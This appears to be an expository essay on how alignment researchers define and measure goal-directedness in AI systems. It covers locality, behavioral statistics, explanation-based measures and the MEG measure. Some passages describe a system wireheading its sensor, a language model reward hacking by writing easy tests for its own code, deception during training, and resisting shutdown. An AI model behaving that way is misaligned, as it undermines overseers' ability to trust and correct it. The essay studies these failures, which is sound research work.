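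In a reply to someone else, Shimi mentioned volume, another measure from distributed computing. It is the number of computers one must consult, provided they form a connected group. On a large square grid, 20,201 computers lie within 100 links of a given one, counting itself, but a shortest path to a single computer at that distance contains only 101. Volume would therefore distinguish the vase from the galaxy while still giving some weight to distance. Shimi did not reply to the numbered comment in the thread, and he did not develop the idea of volume there.

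### A local goal that acts like a distant one

The same commenter ended by doubting that goals about the environment exist. A system can only check its inputs, outputs and internal state, so an environmental goal may just be one for which the system uses all three to guard against fooling itself. The commenter added that people wirehead too, through self-deception, and that any system will wirehead by accident unless it actively looks for signs that it is doing so.

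John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives a reason to doubt the first of these claims, because people can care about things they can never check. Someone might pay to have a name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver left it off, the customer might never find out, but still would not have got what they wanted. Wentworth's post also discusses a person who wants ghosts to be happy. That goal makes sense within the person's model of the world, but if ghosts don't exist, there is no real distance to measure between the person and the goal.

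Shimi suggested in the comments that a better understanding of how to detect locality, from behavior together with assumptions about the agent, might help with Wentworth's problem. The reply he received shows that behavior alone is not enough. Let $X$ be the state of the whole world, $O$ everything the system observes and $A$ its actions. Suppose the system has a utility function $u(X)$ that depends on hidden facts, such as the true temperature of a room. Now average over the hidden facts to get a new utility function:

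$$u'(O,A)=\mathbb{E}[\,u(X)\mid O,A\,]$$

This gives the expected value of $u$ for each combination of observations and actions. If $o$ is what the system has seen so far and $a$ is an action it might take, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u'(O,A)\mid o,\mathrm{do}(a)\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,u(X)\mid o,\mathrm{do}(a)\,]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the system sets its action to $a$. Averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging all at once. Every action therefore has the same expected utility under $u'$ as under $u$, and the system makes the same choices.

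Suppose a system wants a room to be at 23 °C and can either run a heater or hold a lamp to the sensor. It believes that the heater will make the sensor read 23 with probability 0.9. After running the heater, the room is at 23 °C with probability 0.95 if the sensor reads 23, and 0.2 otherwise. The lamp always produces a reading of 23 but leaves only a 0.1 chance that the room is at 23 °C. Under $u$, the heater is worth $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.2=0.875$ and the lamp 0.1. Under $u'$, a reading of 23 is worth 0.95 after running the heater and 0.1 after using the lamp, so the totals are the same. A system that wanted only the reading would value the heater at 0.9 and the lamp at 1, so it would use the lamp.

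This is a serious problem for locality. Because $u'$ depends only on inputs and outputs, it counts as very local, yet it gives the system no reason to tamper with the sensor. A goal about inputs gives a system reason to wirehead when it ignores how those inputs came about, and distance doesn't capture that. The example also bears on Shimi's behavioral thesis, because $u$ and $u'$ lead to the same choice after every history. Even someone who knew the system's complete behavior could not tell which was its goal. This is an instance of Rajcic and Søgaard's point that several models may fit a system equally well.

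The equivalence holds only while the system's model of the world stays fixed. Ordinary learning doesn't break it, because a system that updates on evidence is applying the same model to more observations. But if someone edited the model so that it treated the heater as less reliable, a system with $u$ would recalculate and might act differently, while a system with $u'$ would keep using the old averages. Telling the two apart this way requires access to the system's internals. One review of Wentworth's post objected that people have no fixed model of the world, or that the model is best understood as a starting point for learning, which leaves open how to define their goals as their understanding changes.

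Wentworth gave another reason why behavior may not reveal how far a goal extends. People may value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so those choices give no evidence that they do. Complete behavior handles this case better because it includes what people would do if they could help the strangers.

### Abstraction and later uses

Several people connected locality with abstraction, which means keeping a useful summary of something and discarding the details. One commenter on Shimi's post used Markov blankets to make the connection. A Markov blanket around a variable $X$ is a set of other variables that carries all of its influence on the outside, so anything beyond the blanket depends on $X$ only through some summary $f(X)$. As a rough example, someone who wants a car to move cares about the pressure of the gas in the engine cylinder, not the position of each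 molecule. A system whose goal concerns only things outside the blanket has reason to control $f(X)$ but not the rest of $X$. The commenter thought this resembled instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, but noted that it wasn't quite Shimi's notion of distance.

On this view, a thermostat's goal requires an extremely abstract map of the world, containing only the number on its sensor. An answer to *Problems Involving Abstraction* (2020), a request for examples, described local and distant goals as two abstractions that discard information with completely different results. In the comments on a later post by Shimi, Wentworth agreed that goals and abstraction are linked and added that human goals concern high-level objects such as cars and trees, not individual atoms.

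That post, *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), also discussed how far a goal reaches in time. A system that hides its real goal during training has to plan for a later benefit. Researchers might therefore look for long-range planning, which is hopefully easier to detect than deception itself. Shimi thought a clearer account of long-term goals would help them define what to look for.

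*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021), part of a project that mapped disagreements about AI risk, considers unintended goals that a system learns in training. It says that such goals may be harmless because they are irrational or very local, but that training may favor simple, unbounded goals because they have shorter descriptions.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Separate research on short-sighted, or myopic, training tries to control how far ahead a system learns to plan. Ordinary RL gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a system can learn an early move whose only purpose is to make later cheating possible. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a method that instead trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the future, which provides some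 foresight without rewarding the action for its eventual results.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, receiving reward if its code passed its own tests. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented this by not rewarding the test-writing step for the later success. The method does not stop cheating that takes only one step, and it may perform worse if the overseer cannot tell which actions will lead to good results later.

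Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted goal, since a system could still learn to think far ahead. To judge an action well, an overseer may need to consider what the system will do next, which could give the system a way to manipulate the overseer.

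## Behavioral statistics: scoring every possible goal against everything a system does

The 2020 focus measure takes one goal and returns one number. In 2021 Shimi tried something broader, which was to score a system against every candidate goal on several qualities at once. He took the qualities from a literature review that he, Campolo and Collman had published that January. The review drew five tests for any definition of goal-directedness:

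- Goals cannot include every possible utility function.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better a goal should predict its behavior, compared with a mechanical explanation.
- A more goal-directed system should adapt better to changes in its environment (generalization).
- It should pursue goals over longer timescales (far-sightedness).
- It should reach its goal more efficiently, but its ability to reach the goal in many contexts should matter only up to a minimum.

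Explainability, generalization and efficiency became scores, and the first test became a limit on which goals count. Shimi left out far-sightedness. The review had found that alignment researchers are almost the only people who treat it as part of goal-directedness, probably because the dangers they study involve long-term plans. His earlier locality measure covered how far ahead a goal reaches, but the 2021 scores do not use that measure.

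Shimi first published the scores as "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness" but soon rewrote the post as *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2021) and stopped calling the scores a definition. He believed that goal-directedness depends only on a system's complete behavior, but nobody knows how to interpret that much information directly. He now intended the scores to summarize it in a form that people could reason about. He also replaced the formula for triviality, which measures how easily a system can meet a goal without trying.

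### Which goals count

There are finitely many environments, each with finitely many states. The system is a program $\pi$ that receives observations and returns actions, and each action leads to exactly one next state. A goal $g$ picks out a set of target states $g(E)$ in every environment $E$. For example, if the environments are mazes, the goal "reach the exit" picks out the exit square in each maze.

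The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shimi allowed only goals with $K(g)<K(\pi)$, to exclude those that merely record what the system does, such as "end up wherever $\pi$ ends up". A program for that goal would have to simulate $\pi$, so he expected it to be longer than $\pi$.

This blocks the trick Shah used on the twitching robot, but it can also exclude real goals when the system is simple. For example, "always walk right" is a very short program. A program that finds the right-hand end of every corridor is probably longer, so "reach the right-hand end" would not be a candidate goal.

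### Four scores for each goal

Shimi called the four scores for a goal its focus, reusing the name of his 2020 measure. The complexity score is

$$\text{compl}_g=1-\frac{1}{K(g)}$$

A goal whose shortest program is 10 bits long scores 0.9, and one that needs 1,000 bits scores 0.999. Shimi used this score only to compare goals that were close on the other three scores, as a guide to which was more likely to emerge from training.

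For generalization, let $R_E$ be the set of starting states in $E$ from which some target state is reachable, and $W_E$ the set from which $\pi$ actually reaches one. Then

$$\text{gen}_g=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{|\text{Envs}|}\sum_{E}\left[\frac{|W_E|}{|R_E|}-\text{triv}_g(E)\right]\right),\qquad \text{triv}_g(E)=\frac{1}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps a system acting at random takes before its probability of being in a target state exceeds some threshold. Shimi did not know how to choose the threshold, and he did not specify where the random system starts.

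The efficiency score compares the number of steps $n_\pi(s)$ that the system takes from state $s$ with the number $n^*(s)$ that an optimal policy takes:

$$\text{eff}_g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_\pi|}\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}_\pi}\frac{1}{|W_E|}\sum_{s\in W_E}\frac{n^*(s)}{n_\pi(s)}$$

The sum covers only $\mathcal{E}_\pi$, the environments in which the system succeeds from at least one start.

Consider a corridor of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end, where a system can step left, step right or wait. One system waits once before each step to the right, but if it starts in the leftmost cell it waits forever. It succeeds from 4 of the 5 starts. If the threshold is 45%, a random walker that starts in the middle and stops at the goal needs 10 steps to pass it, so triviality is 0.1 and generalization is $0.8-0.1=0.7$. A threshold of 90% would take 51 steps and give 0.78. From the middle cell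 the system takes 4 steps where 2 would do, and the ratio is the same from the other two cells where it has to move, so efficiency is 0.5. (Starting on the goal gives 0/0, which we have to leave out.)

For the goal "every state", the system always succeeds, but a random walker also succeeds immediately. If we set the smallest possible $m$ to 1, triviality is 1 and generalization is $1-1=0$. This fixes a problem with the 2020 measure, which gave every system the maximum score for this goal.

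However, the correction depends on how fast random behavior reaches the goal, not on whether it is certain to get there. If every path ends in the same goal state after 10 steps, triviality is only 0.1, and every system gets a generalization score of 0.9 even though none could fail to reach the goal.

Generalization also depends on competence, which Shimi had wanted to exclude. If AlphaGo plays only against AlphaZero and always loses, it scores 0 for the goal of winning. If a random player takes 100 moves to lose, the triviality of losing is 0.01 and AlphaGo scores 0.99 for that goal. Shimi suggested choosing a system's most representative goal mainly by generalization. He would pick the top goal if it scored about twice as high as the next, and otherwise say that the system had no clear goal. In this example, his rule would select losing as AlphaGo's goal.

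### Goals against mechanisms

Explainability could still favor winning, because it looks at the moves and not just the result. Shimi takes a policy $\mu$ that RL produces when it trains on the goal, with a reward of −1 in each state outside the goal and 0 on reaching it. The policy need not be optimal, but it must do $n$ times better than random, for some $n$ that he did not know how to set. Its action value $q_\mu(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\mu$ from then on. The deviation of the system from these values, starting from $s$, is

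$$\text{dev}(\pi,\mu,s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)-q_\mu(s_t,a_t)}{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action the system takes at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode or an arbitrary time limit. Explainability averages this over all states $S_E$ of each environment, then over environments, and takes the maximum over policies:

$$\text{expl}_g=\max_\mu\ \frac{1}{|\text{Envs}|}\sum_E\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s\in S_E}\text{dev}(\pi,\mu,s)$$

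Dennett's intentional stance is worth taking only if it beats simpler explanations, so Shimi added a score for mechanical ones. Let $d$ be a program much shorter than $\pi$, with $K(d)<C$ for some small limit $C$, and let $\text{match}(\pi,d,s)$ be the share of steps on which $d$ takes the same action as $\pi$. Then

$$\text{expl}_{\text{gears}}=\max_{K(d)<C}\ \frac{1}{|\text{Envs}|}\sum_E\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s\in S_E}\text{match}(\pi,d,s)$$

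Shimi subtracts this from $\text{expl}_g$. A result near 1 means the goal explains the system better, and a result near −1 means a simple mechanism does. For a robot that walks in circles, the rule "always turn left" might match nearly every action, leaving little for a goal to explain.

But the two scores use different standards. A goal's score drops only slightly when the system picks an action almost as good as the best one, while a mechanical model's score counts a nearly correct prediction as simply wrong. Shimi saw part of this problem and proposed adjusting the formula when some wrong predictions are closer than others. If actions are angles in steps of 5 degrees, for example, a model that is off by one step is surely better than one that points the opposite way.

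### Wentworth's objection

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to some question. If we flip a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. John Wentworth objected in the comments that Shimi had argued only that the scores were relevant to a system's goal-directedness. To call them sufficient, Shimi would also have to argue that no other fact about the system could matter once we know the scores.

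Wentworth also thought the formulas were arbitrary. Explainability uses maximums and averages, but he saw no reason to prefer them to weighted averages or logarithms. He pointed out that adding a constant to every action value leaves a policy's preferences unchanged but changes the score.

A calculation shows how much (the numbers are an illustration, not Wentworth's). Suppose the best action reaches the goal in 3 more steps and the system picks one that takes 5, so the values are −3 and −5. The deviation is

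$$\frac{-3-(-5)}{-3}\approx-0.67$$

If we add 10 to both values, they become 7 and 5, and the deviation is

$$\frac{7-5}{7}\approx0.29$$

The preferences are the same, but the values differ even in sign. If they are negative, as under Shimi's reward, a perfect fit scores 0 and any other fit scores below 0, so explainability is never positive, although he meant all four scores to lie between 0 and 1. If they are positive, a higher score means a worse fit, and taking the maximum over $\mu$ selects the policy that explains the system worst.

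We could easily fix this by dividing by the gap in value between the best and worst actions instead. If the worst action is worth −7, the deviation is $2/4=0.5$ both before and after adding 10. But adding 10 also leaves the square of that ratio, 0.25, unchanged, and Shimi's account gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Wentworth's main point was that if several formulas disagree but look equally plausible, at least one is wrong and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to measure it. He called the scores proxies, like judging whether an AI acts well by counting how often a person presses an approval button. He expected them to fail under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.

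Shimi conceded early on that he could not show the scores were sufficient, but he thought the claim was useful because it was definite enough to test. After a private conversation, he agreed with Wentworth more fully. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations and said it is misleading to present one solution as the answer when there may be many. He was now looking for arguments about generalization, explainability and efficiency that would leave only one solution.

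### The link to safety

Koen Holtman, who had written on how to make advanced AI safe to interrupt, asked in the comments how the scores related to safety and whether a lower number meant a safer system. Holtman was willing to call every AI system goal-directed, since people build them to pursue goals. Shimi answered that he had avoided a single number because the pattern of scores across many goals could be more informative. For example, a system with one goal that scored far higher than the rest on generalization seemed more likely to resist shutdown or seize resources.

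Holtman thought other measures had been more productive: whether a system has an incentive to control something, how much power it has, and how far ahead it plans. Shimi had left out the last of these, far-sightedness.

The post had promised sequels that would apply the scores to problems in alignment. Shimi returned to some of these in August 2021, but by a different route. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2021) opens with an admission that he had been wrong to resist working backward from what the concept is for. He credited Wentworth with pushing him to start from the applications, and he derived requirements from four of them:

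- Only goal-directed systems should be able to have convergent instrumental subgoals, such as self-preservation. Not every goal-directed system need have them.
- Goal-directedness plus some competence should replace the assumption of an optimal policy. Even AlphaGo is not optimal, and optimal play may look very different from merely good play.
- If a trained system is goal-directed, the known arguments about systems that learn the wrong goal in training should apply to it.
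- Systems that choose actions by whether a person would approve should count as less goal-directed than pure maximizers.

These requirements provide a reason to choose one formula over another, which the earlier post lacked. They also make it harder to leave out far-sightedness, because one of the arguments about learned goals concerns deception during training, and only a system that plans for later benefits has reason to deceive. A definition that ignores timescale would therefore count some systems as goal-directed even though the argument doesn't apply to them.

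### Rogers's project

In January 2022 the mathematician Morgan Rogers began a project on goal-directedness under Shimi's supervision, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs* (Rogers, 2022) starts from explainability, the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behavior more simply than a mechanical description does. Rogers hoped for a measure that varied smoothly, and expected it to become uninformative for very simple systems. For example, saying that a ball "wants" to accelerate toward the ground is about as simple as describing its fall.

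Rogers soon ran into the problem that agents can be bad at pursuing their goals. A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water is presumably looking for sugar, but the explanation that it wants to be in the trap fits its behavior better. *Goal-directedness: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs* (Rogers, 2022) tries to solve this by building explanations in layers. An explanation starts with our own model of the world, then adds the agent's model, its goal, its knowledge and the limits of its reasoning. Each layer assumes perfect rationality by default, and any departure from it makes the explanation more complex. The wasp's behavior can be explained by adding that it overestimates its chance of getting out. Similarly, an animal that avoids sweet berries may be unable to tell them from poisonous ones. If a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, eating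 an unknown berry does more harm than good on average when more than about 1 in 50 is poisonous.

The extra layers create new ways to explain any behavior. Shimi suggested keeping the goal simple and giving the agent a sufficiently contrived picture of the world. Rogers extended this to the agent's picture of the world, its goal, the limits on its knowledge and the limits on its reasoning, conjecturing that any one of these four can account for any behavior almost perfectly if it becomes complex enough, even while the others stay minimal. Shah had already shown this for goals, and Stuart Armstrong had more or less shown it for reasoning with his "no free lunch" argument. Rogers did not prove it for the other two.

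A detailed enough account of an agent's reasoning can therefore make its goal irrelevant, even if the account still mentions the goal. Rogers concluded that measuring goal-directedness would require comparing whole classes of explanations while controlling their complexity, because scoring explanations one at a time could not do it. The fourth post in the series was therefore about how to measure the complexity of turning one thing into another, such as our map of the world into the agent's. By then the funding had run out, and Rogers planned to finish the project as a hobby. The series page, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, still describes the project as ongoing and gives no final measure.

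### Two measures with fewer free choices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg had already compared goals with mechanisms in *Agents and Devices* (2018), using probability instead of separate scores. They treat a system's behavior as evidence about whether it is a device, which follows a fixed rule from its history to its actions, or an agent, which learns about its environment and acts to maximize some utility function. Simpler explanations start out more probable, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of those that predict the behavior well. In small simulated worlds, the method classified running in circles as device behavior and heading straight for a particular zone as agent behavior.

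This approach combines accuracy and complexity in a single number. Suppose a mechanical rule and a goal predict a system equally well, but the rule takes 20 bits to describe and the goal takes 24. If each extra bit halves the starting probability, the rule is $2^4=16$ times as probable as the goal. The method also avoids the problem with added constants. It assumes that an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, and adding a constant doesn't change which action is best. However, it treats a slightly worse action and a disastrous one as equally likely mistakes.

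MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, handle mistakes more gradually. They take a utility function $U$ and consider every level of average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level they find the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, which assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. They then score the system by how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts it, compared with guessing at random:

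$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\mu(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Each $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes that decision, and $\mu$ ranges over the maximally random policies.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy does the same, so the average log probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Unlike Shimi's generalization score, the measure does not require the system to succeed often, though a less reliable mouse still gets a lower score.

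It also passes Wentworth's test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any nonzero number. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses well. The better of two actions is therefore $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely as the other whether their utilities are −3 and −5 or 7 and 5.

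Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as goal-directed toward cheese as one that always runs to it. The paper acknowledges this and suggests a version that gives a negative score to systems that do worse than random. The maximum score also grows with the number and size of the decisions, so scores from long and short games are not comparable.

MEG has no counterpart to Shimi's mechanical score, since it compares goals only with random guessing. If the cheese is always on the right, a toy that can only turn right scores as high as a mouse looking for cheese. Varying the cheese's position would give them different scores, as would observing their complete behavior. When the utility function is unknown, MEG searches a chosen class of functions for the best fit. That class must exclude functions that reward whatever the system does, or every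 system with a fixed response to each situation would get the maximum score.

Later work has mostly questioned this approach, as Rajcic and Søgaard did, or moved away from it. In 2025 Tom Everitt, one of its creators, turned to comparing a model's performance with the best it is capable of, which requires knowing the goal in advance. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) returns to studying a system's internal mechanisms. It proposes that researchers intervene on the system to find out whether it stores information about a goal or only appears to have one.
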